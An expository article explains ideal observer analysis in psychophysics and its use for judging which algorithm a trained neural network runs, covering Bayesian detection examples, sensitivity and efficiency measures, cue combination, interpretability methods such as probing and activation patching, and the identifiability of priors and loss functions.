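# Using ideal observer comparisons to identify which algorithm a trained network runs

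## What is an ideal observer, and what counts as a network's algorithm?

An ideal observer is the decision rule with the best possible expected performance on a specified task, given the available evidence. Psychophysicists, who measure how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long compared people with ideal observers. Researchers now make the same comparison with trained neural networks, partly to grade them and partly in the hope of learning how they reach their answers.

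Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, made one such comparison with a guessing game. Each round randomly pairs 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 partners. A small network receives some of the pairs, then gives probabilities for the partner of another symbol. No two symbols share a partner, so every partner that has already appeared is ruled out and the rest are equally likely. After 12 pairs, eight partners remain, and the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/8. This prediction has three bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Over 2,000 new pairings, the uncertainty in the network's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. Two predictions can be equally uncertain and still favour different partners, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler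 divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical, was about 0.001 bits for symbols appearing for the first time in a sequence.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, yields the best predictions in this game. A child could make the same predictions by crossing used partners off a list and splitting the probability evenly among the rest. Applying Bayes' rule literally takes far more work, because it means giving equal probability to all 2.4 billion billion possible pairings, eliminating those that contradict the evidence, and adding up what remains. The network has fewer than three million weights, too few to store a separate probability for each pairing, so it must use some shortcut. Some shortcuts are compressed versions of the Bayesian calculation and others are not obviously Bayesian at all, but they produce the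 same predictions. Agarwal and colleagues say their claim of Bayesian inference is about "the input-output function the transformer computes", and they argue separately about the mechanism using evidence from the network's internals.

### A detection decision, worked through

Kersten and Mamassian's *Ideal Observer Theory* (2009) introduces the subject with a lamp whose switch has a high and a low setting. The observer cannot see the switch and has only a noisy reading from a light meter. To put numbers on their example, suppose the lamp gives an average of 10 units of light on the low setting and 12 on the high setting, and readings are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the meter reads 12.

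The prior is the probability of each possible state of the world before the evidence comes in. If the switch is high as often as it is low, the prior is 0.5 for each setting. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence is under each possible state. Here it is the height of the bell curve at 12, which is 0.199 for the high setting and 0.121 for the low one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

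p(high | 12) = (0.199 × 0.5) / (0.199 × 0.5 + 0.121 × 0.5) = 0.62

This is the posterior, the probability of a state after combining the prior and likelihood. If the switch is high only one time in five, the same reading gives a posterior of 0.29.

To turn a posterior into a decision, the ideal observer needs a loss function, which assigns a loss to each kind of error. For each possible answer, the observer averages the loss over the states of the world, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. If the posterior probability of "high" is 0.29 and both errors have the same loss, the best answer is "low". If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed "high" has a loss of 5, the expected loss is about 1.5 for answering "low" and 0.7 for answering "high", so the best answer becomes "high" even though the evidence and the posterior are the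 same.

| How often the switch is high | Cost of missing a "high" | Posterior for "high" at a reading of 12 | Best answer at 12 | Reading above which "high" is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Same as a false alarm | 0.62 | High | 11.0 |
| One time in five | Same as a false alarm | 0.29 | Low | 13.8 |
| One time in five | Five times a false alarm | 0.29 | High | 10.6 |

Even an ideal observer makes errors. Under the conditions in the top row, it gets the switch wrong about 31 times in 100 because the two bell curves overlap, and no rule can do better with one reading. Which rule is ideal depends on the task, including the prior, the noise and the costs. If the task is to estimate a quantity, such as a distance, and the cost grows with the square of the error, the best response is the posterior mean, which need not be the most probable value.

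In the 1950s, Peterson, Birdsall, Fox, Tanner, Swets and others developed the modern ideal observer as part of a general theory of detecting signals in noise. They and their colleagues applied it first to human hearing and then to vision. In the early 1960s, Horace Barlow used it to study how efficiently people detect faint light. A 1966 book by Green and Swets became the classic account of the theory.

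Networks like the one in the pairing game predict what comes next, so analyzing them also requires the posterior predictive, which is the probability of the next observation averaged over the posterior. Suppose the switch stays where it is and the observer must estimate the probability that a second reading will exceed 12. That probability is 0.50 if the switch is high and 0.16 if it is low. Weighting these by the posterior from the top row, 0.62 for high and 0.38 for low, gives a posterior predictive of 0.37.

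Training pushes a network towards the posterior predictive. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next, and Agarwal and colleagues set out the standard proof that the posterior predictive has the lowest possible average penalty. The proof holds for any architecture, but it doesn't establish whether a given network can reach this optimum or, if it can, by what steps. Successful training should therefore produce a close match whatever mechanism the network uses, which is the main reason to be cautious about inferring the mechanism from the match.

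### Problem, algorithm, implementation

Kersten and Mamassian point out that near-ideal performance rules out every candidate mechanism that would do worse, but it cannot distinguish among mechanisms that would do equally well.

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the algorithm by which it solves or approximates that problem, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. These terms are now the usual vocabulary, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI systems. For a cash register, one of Marr's own examples, the problem is arithmetic. We know a good deal about that problem without opening the machine, for example that the total must not depend on the order in which items are entered. One register might add decimal digits and carry, while another might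 convert everything to binary. Either algorithm could run on gears or transistors.

An ideal observer is a description of the problem and its best solution. Ku and colleagues argue that it can usefully describe even a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the optimum show what still needs explaining at the other levels of analysis. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, in general, using a particular formalism need not commit anyone to a particular level, so a researcher can write Bayesian equations for a network without making any claim about the steps it carries out.

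In practice, people move from claims about behaviour to claims about the algorithm. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, observe that when a Bayesian model fits behaviour well, people are tempted to conclude that the mind applies Bayes' rule. They propose treating that conclusion as a separate hypothesis, the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, which claims that a system's algorithm applies Bayes' rule and does not merely produce outputs that agree with it. A system that satisfies this hypothesis can still perform far from the optimum if its prior is badly wrong, and a system can also reach the optimum without applying the rule.

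Testing such a hypothesis on a network requires a criterion for when the network runs a given algorithm. An algorithm here is the sequence of internal states and operations that produces the outputs, as distinct from the input-output function. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define an algorithm more precisely as a set of variables, each of which depends on others through a fixed function. In their account, a network implements the algorithm if a suitable mapping takes its internal states to those variables, and if interventions on the network have the effects that the corresponding interventions on the algorithm would have.

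Their running example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A lookup table listing every combination would give the same answers, but only the algorithm contains a separate result for the second pair. Reversing that result would reverse the algorithm's answer.

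### Three claims of rising strength

If a network is trained on the lamp task, with the switch high one time in five and both errors penalized equally, the weakest claim one might make is that its answers match the ideal observer's on the readings tested so far. A device that compares the reading with a fixed cut-off of 13.8 would also satisfy this claim, though it contains no prior, likelihood or posterior. Xue and Rahnev use much the same contrast between computing a posterior and comparing evidence with a threshold.

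A stronger claim is that the network represents the quantities in Bayes' rule. A researcher could then find a value in its internal state that equals 0.29 when the meter reads 12, and the correct posterior for every other reading. Even so, the network might determine its output with a simple threshold and never use this value.

A still stronger claim is that the network computes its answers from those quantities. Researchers can test this by changing the quantities inside the network. If its internal prior is 0.2 and a researcher raises it to 0.5, the cut-off should fall from 13.8 to 11, as in the table above. The claim also matters for situations nobody has tested. If the lamp's behavior changes, a fixed threshold will stay the same, but a network that uses a prior could adjust its cut-off by updating that prior.

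In the claim about representation, "represents" means only that the information can be read from the network's internal state. By Geiger and colleagues' stricter criteria, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong about the property. The second criterion already includes part of the strongest claim, so how much a paper claims by reporting "representations of the posterior" depends on which sense it uses.

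### How a transformer works

The network in the pairing game is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single symbols in the game. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one vector for each position in the sequence, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory because each layer reads from it and adds to it without erasing what was there.

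A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head derives three shorter vectors from each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position's query against the keys of the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of values to the current position's vector, after a final learned transformation. Several heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of a whole layer, which apart from some rescaling is just two additions:

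h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the residual stream leaving it. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Training sets the weights, the numbers in those matrices, which then stay fixed. The activations, the vectors themselves, are computed anew for each input. A network with fixed weights can therefore handle a pairing it has never met, because the information it needs is in the pairs it has just received. This is called in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Attention heads might collect the partners already used, and feed-forward blocks might then give those partners low scores and the rest equal scores. But the architecture doesn't force this division of labour, so researchers have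 to examine the trained network to find out whether it occurs.

### Reading internal states and changing them

A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. To look for a posterior, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, computes the true posterior for each input, trains the probe to predict it from the activations, and tests the probe on new inputs. Success is evidence that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the target, or that a powerful probe may be doing the calculation itself.

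That last danger is especially serious for Bayesian quantities. In a task with fixed rules, the posterior is a function of the input, so any layer that preserves the input contains everything needed to compute the posterior. Careful researchers therefore keep their probes simple and run control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much it can learn on its own.

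In ablation, the researcher switches off a component of the network, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value, and measures how much performance drops. If performance collapses, the network needed that component. Performance may survive even if the network normally uses the component, because another component may be able to do the same job. Ablation also doesn't show what a component represents, since a network can need a component to make its predictions even if that component doesn't hold a prior or a posterior.

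Activation patching is more specific. It replaces an activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. In the lamp task, suppose the network first receives a record of recent switch settings, from which it can learn how often the switch is high. The researcher runs it once with a record that is half "high" and once with a record that is one-fifth "high", then copies the activation suspected of encoding the prior from the first run into the second. If that activation works as a prior, the patch should change the output for a reading of 12 from "low" to "high" and leave the output for a reading of 10 at "low". By patching many components and the connections between them, researchers try to isolate a circuit, the set of connected components that carries out a particular computation.

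Of these methods, patching comes closest to testing the strongest claim, because a researcher can make the same swap in the proposed algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm respond alike. Passing this check doesn't prove that the network implements the algorithm; *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the researcher allows to count as "the prior" inside the network, which might be one neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a complicated function of thousands of numbers. The more complicated the permitted function, the less a successful alignment proves.

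## How is an observer's performance compared with the optimum, and what does a shortfall reveal?

Percentage correct is a poor measure of how close an observer comes to the optimum, because it depends both on how well the observer can tell the alternatives apart and on how readily it picks each one. In the lamp task, an observer that answers "high" when the reading is above 11 correctly reports 69% of the high settings (its hit rate) and wrongly reports 31% of the low ones as high (its false-alarm rate). For a second observer with a cut-off of 13.8, the rates are about 18% and 3%. Both observers use the reading equally well and differ only in their cut-offs, which depend on priors and the penalties for errors. Researchers need other methods to recover those priors and penalties.

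Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", leaves the cut-off out. It is the distance between the average evidence in the two states, measured in standard deviations. For the lamp that is (12 − 10)/2 = 1. Researchers estimate it from behaviour with the formula

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The cut-off of 11 gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and the cut-off of 13.8 gives −0.9 − (−1.9) = 1. The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. Many experiments sidestep the cut-off by presenting both stimuli on every trial and asking which one contained the signal. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to about 76% correct.

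Efficiency is the squared ratio of an observer's sensitivity to the ideal observer's sensitivity on the same stimuli:

efficiency = (d′ of observer / d′ of ideal)²

Squaring the ratio of sensitivities makes efficiency a comparison of amounts of evidence. Averaging n independent readings multiplies d′ by the square root of n, so an observer with an efficiency of 25% needs four readings to do what the ideal observer does with one. Kersten and Mamassian point out that measuring both sensitivities at the same signal strength is often impractical, because a person may be close to guessing when the ideal observer makes only a modest number of errors. Researchers therefore often find the signal strength at which each reaches the same performance. This inverts the ratio, so efficiency is the square of the quotient of the ideal observer's required strength and the person's.

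### Detecting a known signal in noise

Many classic measurements use a task whose ideal observer takes only a few lines to derive. Every picture contains noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Half the pictures also contain a known pattern, which adds an amount sᵢ to the brightness of pixel i. If xᵢ is the brightness the observer receives, measured relative to the background, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

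log [p(x | signal) / p(x | no signal)] = (Σ sᵢxᵢ)/σ² − (Σ sᵢ²)/(2σ²)

The last term is the same for every picture, so the best decision depends only on Σ sᵢxᵢ. The ideal observer multiplies each pixel of the picture by the corresponding pixel of the signal, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. This is template matching, which engineers call matched filtering.

Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014) explain in *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* that any quantity that always rises with the likelihood ratio, such as this total, supports the same decisions as the ratio itself. Even an efficiency of 100% would therefore not settle whether the explicit-Bayes hypothesis is true.

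The signal raises the average total by E = Σ sᵢ², known as the signal energy, while the noise gives the total a standard deviation of σ√E. The ideal observer's d′ is therefore √E/σ. A real observer can fall short of this by using the wrong template, which multiplies d′ by ρ, the correlation between its template and the signal. It can also add random noise of its own. If this internal noise contributes r times as much variance to the total as the picture's noise does, then

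efficiency = ρ² / (1 + r)

An efficiency of 25% could come from a perfect template and internal noise with three times the variance of the external noise, or from an observer with no internal noise whose template has a correlation of 0.5 with the signal.

Suppose the signal brightens each of four pixels by one unit, and independent noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal observer adds up the four pixels, has a d′ of 2 and, with a neutral cut-off, is right 84% of the time. One observer uses only the first pixel, so its template has a correlation of 0.5 with the signal. A second adds up all four pixels, but its internal noise adds a variance of 12 to the 4 from the external noise. A third adds up two pixels, and its internal noise adds as much variance to the total as the external noise does. All three have a d′ of 1 and are right 69% of the time, so accuracy on this task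 can't be used to distinguish them.

### Separating noise from a poor template

The distinction between these two kinds of failure goes back to Burgess and Barlow (1983). Legge (1989) explains that people might leave out some of the available information and use the rest perfectly, or use all of it but represent it imprecisely. Three methods help to separate these possibilities, and they give different results for the three imaginary observers.

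| Observer | Same answer when a picture repeats | Signal energy needed for d′ = 1, with picture noise of variance 0, 1 and 9 | Pixels that influence its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one pixel, no internal noise | 100% | 0, 4, 36 | The first |
| Uses four pixels, high internal noise | 64% | 3, 4, 12 | All four equally |
| Uses two pixels, some internal noise | 71% | 2, 4, 20 | The first two |

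The double-pass method presents each picture twice with exactly the same noise. The one-pixel observer repeats every answer, mistakes included. The noisiest observer repeats 64% of its answers, not much more than the 57% expected if its two sets of answers were unrelated but equally accurate. People in two-choice experiments typically repeat their answers on about three trials in four, so a good part of what determines their answer on a given trial is unrelated to the stimulus. A researcher can estimate the amount of internal noise from accuracy and consistency together.

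The method also works with natural images. White and Burge (2024) had three people judge depth in patches of real-world scenes, each answering the same ten thousand trials twice, to compare the limits set by variation in the scenes with those set by internal noise. Conrey and Gold (2009) used response consistency to investigate why people are more efficient in some kinds of visual noise than others. Lower internal noise partly explained why people were more efficient in noise dominated by coarse detail for small striped patches, but not for objects.

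Equivalent-noise measurement varies the external noise instead. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, describe the signal energy a person needs to reach a d′ of 1 with a straight line:

E = (N + N_eq) / J

N is the strength of the noise in the picture. N_eq, the equivalent noise, is the amount of picture noise that would do as much harm as the observer's internal noise. J, the sampling efficiency, measures how well the template fits the signal. Internal noise matters less as picture noise increases, but a poor template raises the energy threshold by the same factor at every noise level. In the table, when the picture noise is 1, the ideal observer's threshold is 1 and the noisy observer's is 4. When the picture noise is 9, their thresholds are 9 and 12, so the noisy observer needs only a third more energy than the ideal. The one-pixel observer needs four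 times the ideal energy in both cases.

Legge and colleagues applied this method to the detection of small increases in contrast, using striped patterns in flickering noise and disks in still noise. The smallest increase people can detect depends on the contrast already present. From the fitted lines, the researchers attributed most of this change to equivalent noise and little to sampling efficiency.

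The interpretation depends on the kind of internal noise. According to Lu and Dosher (1999), Burgess and Colborne could explain their data only by adding internal noise that grows with the external noise, at 0.6 to 0.8 times its amplitude. Such noise makes the line steeper without changing where it starts, so it looks like a poor template in this method. An observer with a perfect template and this extra noise would appear to have a sampling efficiency of 61% to 74%. The double-pass method would reveal the error because it measures randomness from any source.

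Nonlinear processing causes a different problem. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* (Baldwin, Baker and Hess) examines the equivalent-noise method's assumption that the visual system acts as a linear amplifier with added noise. If noise in the picture also suppresses the neural response to the signal, thresholds rise for a reason that this linear model doesn't include.

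Classification images estimate the observer's template. The researcher averages the noise separately for "yes" and "no" trials, then subtracts the "no" average from the "yes" average. Pixels that the observer ignores cancel out, while those that push it towards "yes" appear bright. The image would show only the first pixel for the one-pixel observer and all four for the noisy observer, though the noisy observer's pattern would take more trials to emerge.

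Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, proved that the efficiency of a noisy observer with a linear template can be calculated from its classification image. A researcher can therefore test whether a person fits this model by comparing the efficiency predicted from the person's classification image with the efficiency measured directly. If the two differ, the person is probably doing something that a single template can't describe.

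### How efficient are people?

The most successful early use of efficiency was Barlow's work on faint light, which compared people's performance with the limit set by the random arrival of photons. It followed experiments by Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne in the 1940s. According to Kersten and Mamassian, human efficiency was high enough to rule out any explanation in which the retina must register more than a few photons. Behaviour alone was enough to rule these explanations out, because a retina that worked this way would discard more information than people do.

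For patterns in visible noise, efficiency varies widely with the experiment's design. Burgess and colleagues found a sampling efficiency of 70% for a small striped patch about two cycles wide, in still noise with unlimited viewing time. Kersten found 30% in flickering noise, with the best performance for patches about one cycle wide and a rapid decline for wider ones. Two further studies by Kersten and Barlow, also with flickering noise, found nothing above 30%. Legge and colleagues, who report these figures, explain that a poorly fitting receptive field (the region from which a visual cell collects light) could produce such losses, because a field larger than the signal collects unnecessary noise and a smaller one misses part of the signal. Burgess and Colborne's extra noise could by itself lower efficiency to 70%, so the template in the experiment that found that figure may have been very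 good.

Geisler and colleagues measure the shortfall as the factor by which stimulus variability would have to increase for the ideal observer to perform only as well as a human. For a fixed signal in Gaussian noise, this factor is one divided by the efficiency. It is typically above 10 for targets on a plain background, where the only external variability is in the arrival of photons, and sometimes below 2 for targets in strong pixel noise. The same visual system can therefore appear very inefficient or nearly ideal, depending on how much uncertainty the experimenter adds to the stimulus.

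In an example from Geisler and colleagues, an observer sees two short line segments taken from a natural image, with an object hiding whatever lies between them, and decides whether they belong to the same contour. The ideal observer, which uses the measured statistics of natural contours, is right 87% of the time, and people are right 83% of the time. Increasing the stimulus variability by a factor of 1.5 would close the gap. Geisler and colleagues conclude that people use a decision rule close to the optimal one and have efficiently incorporated the statistics of natural contours, though the result doesn't show in what form people store those statistics.

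In a second example, three people estimated the grey level of a missing pixel in patches of natural images, and their shortfall was much larger. A near-optimal rule had a mean squared error of about 90, in squared grey levels. People's systematic errors alone came to 246, while the random variability in their answers was only 85, so internal noise was not the main cause of the shortfall. The retina is thought to pass on something closer to local contrast than absolute brightness. The same kind of rule, trained on contrast images, matched human performance and predicted the errors people made on individual patches. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from information lost at the retina rather than from poor use of what remains.

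*Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations* (Geisler, 1989) had earlier turned this idea into a general method. It computes how well an ideal observer could do with the information available after each early stage of vision, which divides the overall shortfall into losses at particular stages.

### Combining two cues

Efficiency compares an observer's performance with the best performance possible using all the information in the stimulus. Another kind of test measures how well a person performs with each of two sources of information separately, then uses the results to predict the best possible performance with both. Because this prediction already accounts for the noise in each source, the test measures only how well the person combines them.

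Suppose vision and touch each give an unbiased estimate of an object's height, with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and no height is more likely than another beforehand. The best combined estimate is a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to the reliability of the cue, defined as one divided by its variance:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance of combined estimate = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

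Ernst and Banks (2002) tested both formulas with four people, who judged the height of a ridge about 55 millimetres tall. The participants saw a three-dimensional image of the ridge in a mirror and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The researchers made vision less reliable by adding random noise to the depth of the dots in the image. They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could detect with each sense alone. For touch it was about 8.5% of the height, and for vision it rose from 4% without noise to 20% at the highest noise level.

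Given these figures, the weight on vision should fall from about 0.82 to 0.15. To measure the weights people used, Ernst and Banks secretly made a ridge's seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres, then found which ridge with matching heights seemed equally tall. The measured weights fell much as predicted. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was present. Their precision when using both senses together was also close to the prediction.

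Measuring both the weights and the precision matters, because an observer could produce the right weights without combining the cues. If it used vision alone on 80% of trials and touch alone on the other 20%, its average answer would be the same as if it had weighted them 0.8 and 0.2. But its answers would have exactly twice the optimal variance, even when the cues agree.

| Standard deviations of the two cues | Optimal combination | Better cue only | Switching between cues in proportion to the optimal weights |
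|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

The precision test can barely distinguish optimal combination from always using the better cue, unless the two cues are about equally reliable. If the cues have standard deviations of 2 and 1, optimal combination reduces the standard deviation only from 1.0 to 0.89. Even if an experimenter could record a person's internal estimates directly, measuring a standard deviation to within 5% would take about 200 of them, and a judgment of "taller" or "shorter" carries less information than a direct estimate. The prediction is also uncertain, because it depends on two other measured standard deviations. When the cues are equally reliable, the predicted reduction is 29%, which is far easier to detect.

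Given the average thresholds in Ernst and Banks's experiment, optimal combination should improve on vision alone by only about 10% without noise, and on touch alone by only about 8% at the highest noise level. The strongest evidence from precision therefore comes from the intermediate noise levels, while the weights provide more of the evidence at the extremes. Rosas and Wichmann, and later Scarfe, have criticized the methods of cue-combination research. A study that finds precision "consistent with optimal" needs to show that its data could have ruled out the simpler strategies.

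The result was also obtained under limited conditions. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the early findings of near-optimal combination came from visual and touch signals that coincided in space. Ernst and Banks kept the seen and felt heights within 11% of each other, and they expected that people might discount one sense if the conflict were larger.

They suggested that the brain could combine the two estimates without calculating variances. One group of neurons might respond to seen height and another to felt height, each with a peak of activity around the estimated value. Noise would flatten the peak. Multiplying the two patterns of activity point by point would then produce a combined peak closer to the sharper one, as the formula requires, without any neuron representing a variance or a weight. Researchers have since given language models cue-combination tasks, where correct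 weighting also doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

### Networks measured against the ideal observer

A trained network with fixed weights and no deliberate randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so its answers on a double-pass test would match 100% of the time, however bad they were. Any shortfall must therefore come from systematic misuse of information, which includes discarding some of it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because it draws words at random according to the probabilities its network computes, but researchers can read those probabilities directly.

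Systematic errors can look random. If training leaves small, meaningless weights on pixels that carry no signal, noise in those pixels will shift the network's answer in either direction, and only repeating the same picture will show that the errors are reproducible. The equivalent-noise method can also mislead. A network that ignores very weak signals needs some minimum signal energy even in a noise-free picture, so the fitted line would indicate "internal noise" in a network that has none.

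Brown (1989), in *Neural Networks And Ideal Observers*, pointed out that a single-layer network, which thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs, has the same structure as the matched filter. With the right weights it detects a known signal with 100% efficiency, so any shortfall mainly reflects the training method or incomplete training. This case is unusual in that the network's structure matches the optimal computation and anyone can read the template from the weights.

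For harder tasks, a single weighted sum is no longer ideal. If a known pattern is equally likely to be brighter or darker than the background, the two versions shift the sum in opposite directions, but the best decision depends on the size of the template match regardless of its sign. Brown found that for tasks whose ideal rule involves squares or higher powers of the data, networks trained with the methods of the time were far from ideal, at least when they learned from noise-free examples or small sets of noisy ones.

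Thirty years later, Reith and Wandell (2019) repeated the comparison in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network designed to recognize objects in photographs. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Reith and Wandell simulated a camera whose only noise was the random arrival of about 300 photons per pixel, and trained the network to report whether a known pattern was present. They measured contrast sensitivity, which is one divided by the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5.

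With 300,000 training images, the network's sensitivity was about 3% below the ideal observer's for striped patterns and about 6% below for faces. Squaring the ratio of the network's sensitivity to the ideal observer's gives efficiencies of roughly 94% and 89%. The network also matched the ideal observer when a small striped patch could appear in any of 16 places, a task that no single template can solve. Its sensitivity was 18% below the ideal observer's on repeating textures, and fell to about a third of the ideal observer's on irregular ones.

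Reith and Wandell's most informative test scrambled the pixel positions in one of the striped patterns. The ideal observer treats each pixel separately, so scrambling doesn't affect its performance. The network's sensitivity to the scrambled pattern was 70% below ideal, an efficiency of about 9%. Its success with the intact stripes must therefore have depended on their spatial regularity, which plays no part in the ideal calculation. Reith and Wandell suggest that small shared filters suit repeating or smoothly varying patterns and can't easily represent a pattern in which every region is different. However, they had to train a new network for each pattern and contrast, so the result concerns what this architecture readily learns and doesn't identify the algorithm that any one network runs.

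The linear classifier in the same study shows that a model capable of expressing the optimal rule may not learn it. With photon noise, the ideal rule for a known pattern is still a template, which multiplies each pixel's photon count by the logarithm of the ratio between the counts expected with and without the signal. A linear classifier can implement this rule, but its sensitivity to stripes was about 63% below the ideal observer's, even after more training data had stopped helping. Two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, came close to the optimum for high-contrast stripes but had only half the ideal sensitivity to faces. A good score for one network on one pattern is therefore weak evidence about another network, or even about the same architecture on another pattern.

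Later work in medical imaging has often used networks as substitutes for the ideal observer, because the likelihood ratio is too hard to calculate for realistic images. The goal is to find out how well anyone could detect something such as a tumour from the data a scanner collects. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, trained networks for this purpose and checked them against conventional calculations where those were feasible. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising* (2021) used such a network to study whether removing noise from images helps or harms detection. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (2025) applied the approach to raw data from MRI scanners, adding convolutional layers until detection stopped improving.

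When a network's performance stops improving, it may have reached the optimum or only the limit of that kind of network. Reith and Wandell could recognize the second case because they knew the exact ideal observer for their scrambled stripes. Without an exact ideal observer, the network's score is only a lower bound on the optimum, so its efficiency remains unknown.

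## Can an observer's prior, noise and goals be recovered from its behaviour?

Efficiency compares an observer with the best rule for the prior and penalties that the experimenter chose, but people may use different ones. Someone who expects vertical lines more often than the experiment shows them, or who cares mostly about avoiding large errors, can fall short of the experimenter's optimum while being optimal for their own prior and penalties. Many researchers therefore assume that a person is Bayesian and search for the prior, noise and loss function that would make the person's answers optimal. The search can work only if these components are identifiable, meaning that enough data of a given kind would single out one model among the candidates.

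Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, work through a case with a simple solution. A person estimates a quantity such as length from a measurement m, which equals the true length plus bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. The prior is also a bell curve, with mean ν and standard deviation γ. The best estimate is then

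estimate = αm + (1 − α)ν, where α = γ²/(γ² + σ²)

The posterior is symmetric, so its mean, median and mode coincide and the usual loss functions all lead to the same estimate. Over many trials, the average answer rises by α for each extra unit of true length, and the answers to any one length have a standard deviation of ασ. If α is 0.8 and ασ is 1.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the prior has one of 4. The prior's mean is the length at which the average answer is correct.

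Even this calculation assumes that the person knows how noisy the measurements are. Someone who wrongly believed that the noise had a standard deviation of 4, and whose prior had a standard deviation of 8, would have the same α and give the same answers. The calculation also assumes that all the variability in the answers comes from sensory noise. If an unsteady hand causes most of it, and the senses contribute a standard deviation of only 0.8 to the answers, then the sensory noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 2.

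### Different observers with the same answers

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, write the general estimation problem as

estimate(m) = the value ŝ that minimizes ∫ q(m | s) q(s) L(s, ŝ) ds

Here s ranges over the possible stimuli, q(s) is the observer's prior, q(m | s) is the likelihood the observer assumes, and L(s, ŝ) is the loss for answering ŝ when the true stimulus is s. The observer's answer depends only on the product of the prior, likelihood and loss, so doubling the prior for one stimulus and halving the loss for every error on that stimulus leaves the answer unchanged.

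In the lamp task, an observer that expects the high setting one time in five and penalizes both errors equally has a cut-off of 13.8. An observer that expects the two settings equally often has the same cut-off if it treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. So does an observer that expects the high setting one time in three, penalizes both errors equally, and believes the meter's noise has twice its real variance.

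Researchers usually avoid the problem by fixing one component. They might assume a form for the noise, pay people according to a known loss function, or measure a component in a separate experiment. Acerbi and colleagues wanted to find out, before running an experiment, whether such restrictions would be enough. They built a large family of simulated observers with flexible priors, noise and loss functions, and chose one as the true observer. They then calculated which others would respond too similarly to be distinguished from it in a given number of trials.

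Their first case was an experiment in which people see two flashes and then reproduce the interval between them. In the baseline design, the simulated observer completes 500 trials with intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and another 500 with intervals of 847 to 1,200 milliseconds. The analysis recovered the prior's mean fairly well but underestimated its width. It could not properly separate sensory noise from the motor noise in the reproduced interval, and an error in estimating the sensory noise leads to a matching error in the estimated width of the prior, as in the example of the unsteady hand.

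Acerbi and colleagues compared this design with three alternatives. Spending all 1,000 trials on one range of intervals helped only slightly. Encouraging the observer to report the most probable interval made recovery worse, even though it might seem to help identify the loss function. Measuring motor noise in a separate experiment removed most of the ambiguity, and the design with this measurement had a 79% chance of recovering the prior for the short intervals more accurately than any of the others. The loss function remained hard to identify, so Acerbi and colleagues advised caution about published claims that people use a particular loss function when judging time.

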